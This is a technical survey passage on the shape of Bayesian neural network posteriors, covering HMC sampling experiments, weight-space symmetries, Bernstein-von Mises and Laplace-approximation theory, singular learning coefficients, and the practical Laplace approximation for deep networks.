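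They set the length of each path to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a round Gaussian as wide as the prior, a path of that length would make each sample independent of the one before. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of $10^{-5}$, one path takes 70,248 steps, and each step requires a pass through the training set. They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for 720 in total. The three chains took about 61 million passes, compared with 500 to train a single network and 25,000 to train an ensemble of 50. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

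### Chains that agree on predictions but not on weights

Izmailov and colleagues used a statistic called $\hat{R}$ to check whether the chains had covered the posterior. It compares the spread of the pooled samples with the average spread within one chain. A value near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all the chains together. A much larger value means the chains are stuck in different regions.

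For the predicted probabilities on test images, 91% of the values were below 1.1. For a second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, 98% were below 1.1. For the weights, most values were also small, but enough were very large to show that the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space. With the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

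A single chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so if its samples make diverse predictions, the probable region must be connected and contain many different functions. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from the same chain and saw three apparently separate peaks. The chain had travelled between them, so a probable route must exist outside that plane. A Gaussian centred on one peak would miss the other two.

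Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, concluded that even state-of-the-art methods using impractical amounts of computation do not represent the posterior faithfully. The 2021 results give some reason to doubt that sampling on this scale does. One chain chose the same class as the other two combined on 94% of clean test images, but on only 86% of corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues themselves say that no check can prove convergence, because a sampler may always have missed a region that holds most of the probability.

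### Accuracy, calibration and corrupted images

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. "Agreement" is the share of test images for which a method predicts the same class as HMC. For HMC, it is measured between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images (%) | Agreement, clean images (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
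| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

On clean images, HMC had the highest accuracy and the best likelihood of the four methods, without artificial sharpening of the posterior. The deep ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than the mean-field Gaussian's were, although of the two only the Gaussian is fitted to the posterior.

The gains did not extend to calibration. The single network had the worst ECE and was strongly overconfident, while the other methods had similar ECEs and were slightly underconfident. The ensemble and the mean-field Gaussian were the best calibrated on CIFAR-10. HMC was only slightly better than the ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 images from out-of-distribution ones. Its AUROC was 0.857 against the ensemble's 0.853 on CIFAR-100 images, and 0.881 against 0.853 on photographs of house numbers. A specialised detector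 reached 0.991 on the house numbers.

Each sampled network was a worse classifier than an ordinarily trained one. On some test images, some samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Averaging many confident networks that disagree can still produce sensible predictions, and this more than made up for the samples' individual weakness on clean images, but not on corrupted ones. In a small MNIST experiment with heavy noise added to the test digits, a single HMC sample was right about 20% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network. Later work by Izmailov, Nicholson and others traced this poor performance on corrupted images to weights that the training data don't constrain, so their posterior stays the same as their prior.

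The shape of the prior mattered little, and Cheng and colleagues later found the same with approximations that need less compute. On IMDB, HMC reached 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians.

### Larger samples since 2021

Researchers have since sampled much larger networks, but with the shortcuts that Izmailov and colleagues avoided. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) tests a small-batch sampler on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, about 40 times as many as the ResNet-20, and on an image classifier with 22 million. Sommer and Rügamer report that its predictions were at least as good as those of deep ensembles on both networks.

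Sommer and Rügamer defend leaving out the accept-or-reject test, which in very high dimensions rejects almost every proposal unless the steps are tiny. In the 2021 experiments, making the steps 50 times longer cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%. Sommer and Rügamer argue that a poor starting point or too few samples usually causes more error than the step size does. They also replace a few long chains with many parallel ones, each starting from an ordinarily trained network.

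These runs suggest that the good in-distribution predictions were not limited to one small network. They provide less evidence about the posterior's exact shape. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale. They also consider $\hat{R}$ uninformative for weights, since different weights can give the same function, and warn that applying it to predictions can favor chains that are too similar. Most of what is known about the posterior's shape therefore comes from theory and small networks.

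### Many settings, one function

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Examples include reordering the hidden units, which Hecht-Nielsen studied in 1990, and rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit. If a unit has an odd activation function such as tanh, flipping the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights is also a symmetry, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. A single layer of 16 tanh units therefore has $2^{16}$ sign patterns and $16!$ orderings, or about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ equivalent versions of any setting of the weights.

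Reordering units or flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so under the isotropic Gaussian prior every such copy of a peak is exactly as high as the original. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, write the posterior as an equal mixture of reordered copies. As a result, all hidden units in a layer have the same distribution of weights, because any role that one unit fills in one copy is filled by another unit in another copy.

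Rescaling changes the sum of the squared weights, so the prior favours one point on the curve of equivalent settings, as in the earlier example where $w_1 w_2 = 3$. Laurent and colleagues proved that this point is unique for a given network. However, small image classifiers trained with weight decay never reached it, so ordinary training does not remove all of the freedom to rescale.

Since the copies all make the same predictions, a sampler does not have to visit every one. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports a proof that a small selection of peaks is enough to target the exact predictive distribution.

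The copies can make a Gaussian approximation fail. Suppose a network has two ReLU units whose outgoing weights are both 1 and whose incoming weights are 1 and −1. It computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and the same function. Halfway between these two settings, both incoming weights are 0 and the output is 0 everywhere. A Gaussian spread over both peaks has its centre there. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) found that variational inference with a single-peaked distribution can end up between equivalent peaks, which worsens both its predictions and its fit to the posterior. Its analysis suggests that the problem grows with the width of the network. Averaging the approximation over all reorderings of the units prevented the problem.

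### From a butterfly to a round cloud

Extra units can join separate peaks together. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues first show this in a network simple enough to analyse by hand:

$$f(x) = x \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}.$$

This network has one input, one output and $M$ hidden units with no nonlinearity. Its $2M$ weights can represent only straight lines through the origin, with slope $\beta = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}$. Suppose the data come from a line of slope 1 with a little noise.

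With $M = 1$, the two weights must multiply to about 1, so they have the same sign. The posterior follows two curved branches and is highest near $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the points on the branches closest to the origin. If the prior is not too narrow, a plot of the posterior over the two weights looks like a butterfly.

With more units, the posterior gains a rotational symmetry. The slope is the inner product of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so rotating both together changes neither the slope nor the isotropic Gaussian prior. Among settings with slope 1, the sum of squares is smallest when both vectors equal the same unit vector. For $M = 1$ there are only two such settings, with both weights equal to 1 or both equal to −1. For $M = 2$ they form a circle, and for larger $M$ a sphere, so a path of constant posterior density connects any two of them.

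The covariance of a pair of weights follows from symmetry alone. Suppose the data fix the slope at exactly $\beta$. All $M$ products have the same expected value by symmetry, and they add up to $\beta$, so each has an expected value of $\beta/M$. Flipping the signs of a pair changes nothing, so each weight has mean zero, and the expected product is the covariance. With $\beta = 1$ and a prior variance of 1, the exact values are:

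| Hidden units $M$ | Variance of each weight | Covariance of a pair | Correlation of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At $M = 100$, every weight setting in the posterior has a slope of exactly 1, whereas under the prior the slope has a standard deviation of 10. The data have therefore fixed the slope, and the posterior is not a simple Gaussian, even though a plot of any one weight or any pair looks almost exactly like the prior, a round Gaussian cloud.

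Suppose we approximate this posterior with a 200-dimensional Gaussian that has the correct mean and covariance matrix. Under this Gaussian, the slope has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 9.9, so the predictions are nearly as uncertain as those of an untrained network. The data determine a sum of 100 products. Because this constraint is spread across so many products, it barely changes the distribution of any one pair of weights, and a covariance matrix contains only information about pairs.

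### Spare units in ReLU networks

ReLU networks lack this rotation symmetry, but spare units have a similar effect. Suppose a small network fits the data using a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 2, so that it contributes $4\max(0, x)$. A wider network can split this contribution between two units, one with both weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to $\sqrt{3}$, which contribute $\max(0, x)$ and $3\max(0, x)$. The squared weights add up to 8 in both networks, so they fit the data equally well and have the same penalty from the prior. The same is true of any other split made this way, so the posterior has a continuous surface of equally high points instead of isolated peaks.

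Kobialka and colleagues proved that, near this surface, the shares of the work follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs, so the shares become more even as $p$ grows. When two units split the work, each unit's share averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for 5 inputs and 0.05 for 99. As more units share the work, the mean of each weight and the covariances between the units' weights approach zero.

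The proof assumes that the posterior puts substantial probability near the weight settings that fit the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. The linear network casts some doubt on this. With 100 hidden units, the smallest sum that gives a slope of 1 is 2, but the average under the posterior is about 198. Settings further out are individually less probable, but there are so many more of them that they hold nearly all the probability. The theorem therefore describes the region around the most probable settings, and a sampler may draw most of its samples elsewhere.

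A second result, which does not need this assumption, holds for ReLU networks of any depth without biases, under a prior with the same variance for every weight. Going from the prior to the posterior changes the expected sum of squared weights by the same amount in every layer. If that amount is 5 times the prior variance, the average squared weight is 2% above the prior's in a layer of 256 weights and 31% above it in a layer of 16. This may be one reason why the weights in large middle layers look so much like their prior.

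Experiments support this. On a small regression problem, predicting the noise made by aircraft wing sections, Kobialka and colleagues drew 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. Weights in the middle layers had smooth distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while many in the first and last layers had distributions that were tightly concentrated or had several peaks. The posterior of a much smaller network on the same data had clearly separated clusters.

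The smooth shapes emerged from pooling many chains, since a single chain is unlikely to move between different ways of dividing the computation among hidden units. In the larger networks, almost every sample contained redundant groups of hidden units, between which weight can shift without changing the output on the training data. The intricate correlations that remained show that the data had still shaped the posterior as a whole.

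Predictions needed far fewer chains than the plots did. The log predictive density rose quickly over the first 10 to 20 chains and slowly after that. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use sampling, but it doesn't prove that the chains found every important region, since chains that start in similar ways could all miss the same one.

### Predictions with several peaks

Peaks that are symmetric copies of each other always make the same predictions, but other peaks can make different ones. For example, a network with a single unit that squares its input, $f_b(x) = (x + b)^2$, might be trained on one nearly noiseless example with input 0 and label 1. The settings $b = 1$ and $b = -1$ fit this example equally well, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero makes them equally probable. At $x = 1$, however, they predict 4 and 0. The predictive distribution there has two peaks, and its mean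 of 2 is very unlikely under the model. A Gaussian approximation centred on $b = 1$ would give a predictive distribution concentrated near 4.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, looked for this effect in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. To avoid sampling, they replaced the continuous prior on the hidden-layer weights with a list of 200,000 settings drawn from a Gaussian. Once the hidden layer is fixed, fitting the output weights is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact Gaussian solution. The predictive distribution is a weighted average of 200,000 known Gaussians, in which settings that explain the training labels better count for more.

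Some of the distributions had several peaks. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings on the list made a noticeable contribution. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, one setting often dominated, leaving a single peak. This may partly be due to the length of the list. As the data grew, the settings differed more in how well they explained the labels, so a longer list might have included others that did nearly as well as the dominant one.

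They therefore built 1,000 hidden-layer settings, without reordering or rescaling, that should all explain the training labels equally well. These settings still gave different predictions, and distributions with several peaks now also appeared when there were as many examples as hidden units.

The predictive variance also rose when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples increased in proportion. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kong and Kim, which requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than the number of examples, because here the number of weights grows with the square of the number of examples. The inputs were random Gaussian vectors, and the variance may be lower for data with more structure, such as photographs.

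Fisher and Marzouk conclude that single-peak approximations are overconfident. They acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between their peaks, leaving one broad peak. Even then, an approximation built around one good setting of the weights would be too narrow. The HMC samples, which did use a continuous prior, don't show whether the gaps fill in. On some images the sampled networks switched between near-certainty for the true class and near-certainty against it, but this could happen without gaps, because converting a network's outputs to probabilities pushes even a smooth spread of outputs towards 0 and 1.

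## When does theory say that a posterior is close to Gaussian?

The posteriors in the last section had several peaks, or whole surfaces of equally good settings, yet the most common approximation is a single Gaussian. The argument for it comes from models with few parameters and plenty of data, where the posterior shrinks around one peak. Near a smooth peak, the log posterior is close to a parabola, and a density whose logarithm is a parabola is Gaussian.

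### Expanding the log posterior around its peak

Let $V(w)$ be the negative log posterior and $\hat{w}$ the MAP estimate, where $V$ is lowest. With $u = w - \hat{w}$, the Taylor expansion is

$$V(w) = V(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top H u + \tfrac{1}{6} \sum_{i,j,k} T_{ijk}\, u_i u_j u_k + \dots$$

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives at $\hat{w}$, and $T$ contains the third derivatives. There is no linear term because the slope at the lowest point is zero. Dropping everything after the quadratic term leaves a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, which is the Laplace approximation. This approximation is exact for the one-weight regression model because that model has no terms beyond the quadratic.

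In other models, the approximation is good if the later terms are small wherever the posterior has most of its probability. With one weight and $n$ examples, every derivative of $V$ is roughly proportional to $n$, so the posterior's standard deviation is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. One standard deviation from the peak, the quadratic term is 1/2 for any $n$, while the cubic term is roughly proportional to $n \times (1/\sqrt{n})^3 = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

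Suppose a classifier ignores its input and always gives the positive class the probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. If 80% of the labels are positive and the prior on $w$ is flat, the posterior peaks at $w = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. With 10 labels, the posterior is lopsided. When it and its Gaussian approximation are scaled to the same height at the peak, the posterior is 1.76 times as high as the Gaussian two standard deviations above the peak and 0.57 times as high two standard deviations below it. With 1,000 labels, these ratios are 1.07 and 0.94.

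With $d$ weights, typical draws from the posterior lie at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the peak, so the posterior stays near the peak only if $d$ is much smaller than $n$. The cubic term can reach about $d/\sqrt{n}$ for typical draws, so it is negligible only under the stronger condition that $d^2$ is much smaller than $n$.

### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

The classical result is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. If the data come from the model with true weights $w^*$, then as $n$ grows

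$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat{w}_{\text{ML}},\; \tfrac{1}{n} I(w^*)^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat{w}_{\text{ML}}$ is the weight setting that maximises the likelihood and $I(w^*)$, the Fisher information, is the average curvature that one example contributes. The approximation error is usually a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

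The limit does not depend on the prior. A region with 95% posterior probability also contains the true weights in about 95% of data sets. Kong and Kim's concentration theorem does not guarantee this coverage.

Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, set out conditions much like the classical ones:

- One weight setting maximises the likelihood, and one maximises the posterior.
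- Near those points, the log likelihood and log prior have three derivatives, and the third is bounded.
- The curvature at the peak is positive in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse.
- Every setting outside a neighbourhood of the peak fits worse, by at least some amount $\kappa$ per example.
- The prior is positive around the peak.

Their results don't require the model to be correct, because they measure how close the Laplace approximation is to the posterior, and a posterior for a wrong model can be almost perfectly Gaussian.

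### How much data is enough?

Until recently, the proofs required $n$ to be much larger than $d^3$. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) lowered this to $d^2$ for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The error of the Gaussian approximation is at most about $d/\sqrt{n}$, times a factor that depends on the model. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) proved that the requirement cannot be relaxed in general, because the error in one logistic regression model is at least a constant times $d/\sqrt{n}$. A model with 100 weights therefore needs far more than 10,000 examples.

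The same paper derives a correction from the third derivatives. In the classifier with 10 labels, the Laplace approximation gives a posterior mean of 1.39, the corrected approximation gives 1.57, and the exact value is 1.59.

When $d$ lies between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$, the posterior can still concentrate near its peak without being Gaussian. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, approximate it by passing Gaussian samples through an explicit polynomial. The total variation error is at most of order $d^{L+1}/n^L$, where a larger $L$ means a more elaborate polynomial. Ignoring constants, with $d = 10{,}000$ weights and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ examples, the bound for a plain Gaussian is about 10, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound for $L = 3$ is 0.01. But these results still require one peak with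 positive curvature and many more examples than weights.

A Gaussian can be close to the posterior in total variation and still have an inaccurate mean or variance. Suppose a posterior has 99.9% of its probability in a Gaussian of variance 1 and 0.1% in a second bump 100 units away. The main Gaussian is within 0.001 of this posterior in total variation, but the posterior variance is 11. Kasprzak and colleagues therefore also bound the errors in the mean and covariance, using bounds that can be computed from the data without knowing the true weights.

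One term of their bound on total variation accounts for probability far from the peak and is proportional to $n^{d/2} e^{-n\kappa}$. Without its constant, this term is below 1 only if $\kappa$ exceeds $d \log n/(2n)$. For the ResNet-20 that Izmailov and colleagues sampled, with about 270,000 weights and 40,960 images, this threshold is 35. Setting every weight to zero gives all ten classes equal probability, and the loss is then only 2.3 per image. $\kappa$ therefore cannot reach 35, and the bound is useless for this network.

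### Which conditions a deep network breaks

| Condition | In a deep ReLU network |
|---|---|
| One best weight setting | Reordering the units gives equally good copies, and other peaks give different functions |
| Three derivatives | The output has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off |
| Positive curvature in every direction | For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, more than ten million directions leave the training outputs unchanged to first order |
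| $n$ much larger than $d^2$ | For the same network, $n$ is 50,000 and $d^2$ is about $10^{14}$ |
| Positive prior density | An isotropic Gaussian prior satisfies this |

An isotropic prior adds curvature $1/\sigma_p^2$ in every direction, which often makes $H$ invertible, but this contribution doesn't grow with $n$.

A trained network may not be at a peak of the posterior. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the curvature of the loss for OpenAI's open-weight language model with 120 billion parameters on the WikiText-2 text collection. The curvature was strongly negative in some directions, so the loss on that text would fall steeply along them, and a Gaussian would need a negative variance there. The paper calls the result only indicative, because OpenAI's training data are unknown.

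Breaking these conditions removes the guarantee, but it doesn't tell us what the posterior looks like instead.

### A posterior with no curvature at its peak

A two-weight network is enough to show what can happen. Let $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight and noise of variance 1. Suppose that the true product is 0 and that $n$ examples at $x = 1$ have labels averaging exactly 0. Relative to its maximum, the likelihood is

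$$e^{-n (w_1 w_2)^2/2}.$$

The likelihood is at its maximum everywhere on both axes, because the product $w_1 w_2$ is 0 if either weight is 0. The prior puts the MAP estimate at the origin, where all second derivatives of $(w_1 w_2)^2$ are zero. The only curvature there comes from the prior, so the Laplace approximation is identical to the prior for every $n$. With 10,000 examples, the approximation gives $w_1 w_2$ a standard deviation of 1, while the exact posterior value is about 0.009.

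The evidence goes wrong too. The likelihood is high roughly where $|w_1 w_2| < 1/\sqrt{n}$, a cross-shaped region along the two axes. At a distance $w_1$ from the origin, the arm of the cross has a half-width of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, w_1)$. Adding up these widths gives

$$\int_{1/\sqrt{n}}^{1} \frac{dw_1}{\sqrt{n}\, w_1} = \frac{\log n}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

so the evidence shrinks like $\log n/\sqrt{n}$. If the data determined both weights separately, the region would be a disc with a radius of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the evidence would shrink like $1/n$. At $n = 10{,}000$, these expressions are 0.092 and 0.0001, a ratio of about 900. They omit constants. Including them for the standard Gaussian priors changes the first to 0.043 and leaves the second at 0.0001.

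This also matters when the true product is only close to 0. With 10,000 examples, the data determine the product to within about 0.01, so a true value of 0.001 gives nearly the same cross. Spare hidden units in a network have the same structure. If the weight leaving a unit is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output, and if the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit are zero, its outgoing weight has no effect.

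### The learning coefficient

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular, including neural networks. Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of singular models in which the evidence satisfies

$$-\log p(D) \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1) \log\log n,$$

where $L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss per example at the best weights. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ and its multiplicity $m$ describe how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as one demands a better fit. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The product model has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, which gives $\log n/\sqrt{n}$.

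Twice the learning coefficient acts as an effective number of parameters, so the product model effectively has one parameter, although it has two weights. If the true product is 3 instead of 0, the weight settings that give it form a smooth curve, and $\lambda$ is still 1/2 but $m$ is 1. This $\lambda$ is the number of weights, two, minus the one rescaling freedom, divided by two. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proved that the same count gives $\lambda$ for networks with polynomial activations, at functions whose weight settings all meet a condition called "good". At other functions, $\lambda$ can be smaller. For example, if the network computed $w_1 w_2^2 x$, $\lambda$ would be 1/2 when the true slope is 3 but 1/4 when it is 0.

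The local learning coefficient applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one solution. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller coefficient has the higher posterior probability. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the log probability of solution $b$ exceeds that of solution $a$ by approximately $(\lambda_a - \lambda_b)\log n$. With 50,000 examples and coefficients of $\lambda_a = 100$ and $\lambda_b = 90$, the difference is about 108, so solution $b$ is about $e^{108}$ times as probable. A Laplace approximation at each solution, which assumes positive curvature in every direction, would subtract the same $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ from both log probabilities.

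### Measurements in trained networks

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an estimator of this coefficient that works on large networks. It samples weights near the trained solution, using small batches of data and a penalty that keeps the samples close. The estimate is the average increase in loss from the trained solution to the samples, multiplied by $n/\log n$. Each direction with ordinary quadratic curvature adds about 1/2 to the estimate, and a completely flat direction adds nothing.

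Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, whose exact coefficients are known, and found it accurate. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates along with better test accuracy. Nobody knows the true coefficients of this network, so they compare estimates between similarly trained networks instead of relying on the absolute values.

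*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the coefficient for the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. To check the estimates independently, the researchers rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Rounding should raise the loss less at a more degenerate solution. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The researchers warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

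The estimate also changes during training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes sudden jumps when new internal structure forms, seen so far mostly in relatively small networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have matched such jumps to known events only after training, and nobody has yet predicted one.

These measurements are only indirect evidence about whether a posterior is close to Gaussian. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, showed that the estimator is insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain strength. This explains why it can work at weights that are not an exact minimum, but it also means that the estimate describes the loss for a simplified version of the data. Few exact values are available for comparison. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026)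 lists them for linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer, and gives upper bounds for more networks with one hidden layer. The estimates are good evidence that large networks are degenerate, but they don't measure how far forecasts from a Gaussian approximation would be from those of the exact posterior.

### Where the Gaussian picture does hold

If all layers but the last are fixed, as in the experiment by Fisher and Marzouk, regression gives an exactly Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights for any number of examples. For classification, the last layer is a generalised linear model, so the $d^2$ condition applies. The condition can be hard to meet even for one layer. The last layer of a ResNet-18 for ten classes has 5,130 weights, so with 50,000 images $d/\sqrt{n}$ is about 23.

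The theorem might be too pessimistic here, because total variation compares all 5,130 weights at once and small errors in many directions add up, but a single forecast depends on only a few combinations of the weights. Katsevich's correction gives the main part of the error for each chosen quantity separately.

The number of weights also matters less if the data determine only a few directions. *Laplace and Saddlepoint Approximations in High Dimensions* (2021) cites a result by Spokoiny for models with a Gaussian prior and a concave log likelihood, which requires the cube of an effective dimension, rather than of $d$, to be much smaller than $n$. In directions that the data don't inform, the posterior is the same as the prior, which is already Gaussian. This reasoning is less reliable for deep networks because their log likelihood isn't concave. In the linear network with 100 hidden units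 from the previous section, the posterior looked like the prior in nearly every direction, but the best-matching Gaussian gave badly wrong forecasts.

Very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes, so with Gaussian noise the posterior over functions is close to Gaussian even if the posterior over weights is not. This requires that the data set not grow with the network. Fisher and Marzouk found predictive distributions with several peaks when there were as many examples as hidden units.

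Finally, the Taylor argument works around any one peak that has positive curvature in every direction, even if there are other peaks elsewhere.

### One Gaussian for each peak

A posterior with several such peaks calls for a mixture of Gaussians. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, put a Laplace approximation at each of the $K$ peaks and give peak $k$ a weight proportional to

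$$c_k \propto e^{-V(\hat{w}_k)} \det(H_k)^{-1/2},$$

which is the peak's height times its volume. If two peaks of a one-weight posterior are equally high, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, they get weights of 25% and 75%. In the earlier example of a unit computing $(x+b)^2$, the peaks at $b = 1$ and $b = -1$ each get half. The mixture therefore reproduces both peaks of the forecast at $x = 1$.

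Egéa and colleagues proved that the distance between the mixture and the posterior shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ controls how concentrated the posterior is. This is the same rate as for a single peak. The curvature at every peak must stay above a fixed positive level as $n$ grows, and the third derivatives near the peaks must be bounded. Their explicit bound also assumes that the posterior's tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's and that $n$ grows at least like $d^3$.

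They then drew samples from the mixture and reweighted them to correct the remaining error. They tested this on a network with one input, two tanh units and seven weights, including biases, fitted to 100 noisy observations. The posterior had eight peaks. As they reduced the noise, the reweighted samples became almost as useful as exact posterior draws. Sampling from the prior instead becomes less efficient as the noise falls, and in theory the efficiency drops like $n^{-d/2}$ for a posterior with one peak.

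Two orderings of the units and four patterns of sign flips account for exactly eight peaks, so all eight presumably represent the same function. A Gaussian at one peak would then have predicted as well as the mixture. The mixture helps prediction when the peaks represent different functions, which this experiment didn't test. A spare unit would also break the curvature condition, because only the prior would provide curvature in some directions, and the prior's share of the curvature vanishes as $n$ grows.

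The method also needs a list of all the important peaks. Egéa and colleagues assume that the user has found them by numerical optimisation, and they leave open how much a missed peak would harm the results. In a large network, nobody can check that the list is complete.

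## How does the Laplace approximation work in a deep network?

The Laplace approximation makes a trained network Bayesian by centering a Gaussian on its trained weights. Deep networks violate most of the conditions that guarantee this Gaussian resembles the posterior, and naive use of the method can make a good classifier perform badly. Changing only the prediction step recovers most of the lost performance, but the predictions then come from a simpler model than the network itself.

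### From a trained network to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Train the network with weight decay, which gives the MAP estimate $\hat{w}$.
2. Estimate the curvature of the training loss at $\hat{w}$.
3. Add the precision of the prior, $1/\sigma_p^2$, in every direction.
4. Invert the sum to get the covariance of the Gaussian.
5. Predict by averaging over this Gaussian.

The second step needs an approximation. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss has two parts. The first contains only first derivatives of the network's outputs. The second multiplies the network's second derivatives by its errors on the training labels. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first part and drops the second:

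$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top \Lambda_i\, J(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \Big(G + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_p^2} I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $J(x)$ holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight at $\hat{w}$, and $\Lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. $\Lambda_i$ is $1/\sigma^2$ in regression and $p(1-p)$ in a two-class classifier that gives one class the probability $p$. Unlike the full second derivative, $G$ is never negative in any direction, so $\Sigma$ always exists.

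The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the network becomes more certain. It is 0.25 for an example classified with probability 0.5 and about 0.001 for one classified with probability 0.999. When a network is nearly certain about all its training labels, the data therefore add little precision, and the prior variance determines most of the Gaussian's width.

There are two ways to do the last step. The obvious one draws weights from the Gaussian, runs the network with each draw and averages the outputs. The other replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate,

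$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_{\hat{w}}(x) + J(x)(w - \hat{w}),$$

which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. This is linearised Laplace. No sampling is necessary, because a linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian: the output at $x^*$ has mean $f_{\hat{w}}(x^*)$ and variance $v = J(x^*)\,\Sigma\, J(x^*)^\top$. Regression adds the noise variance. In a two-class problem, a standard approximation divides the output by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ before converting it to a probability. An output of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 on its own and 0.79 if $v$ is 10.

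### Making the curvature matrix small enough

For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, $\Sigma$ has about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take nearly 500 terabytes, and the time to invert a matrix of this kind grows with the cube of the number of weights. Every practical version therefore ignores some of the correlations or some of the weights.

| Version | What it keeps | Numbers to store, ResNet-18 with ten classes |
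|---|---|---|
| Full | All correlations | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Diagonal | A variance for each weight | 11 million |
| Kronecker-factored | Approximate correlations within each layer | About 94 million |
| Last layer | All correlations among the last layer's 5,130 weights | 26 million |
| Subnetwork of 40,000 weights | All correlations among the chosen weights | 1.6 billion |

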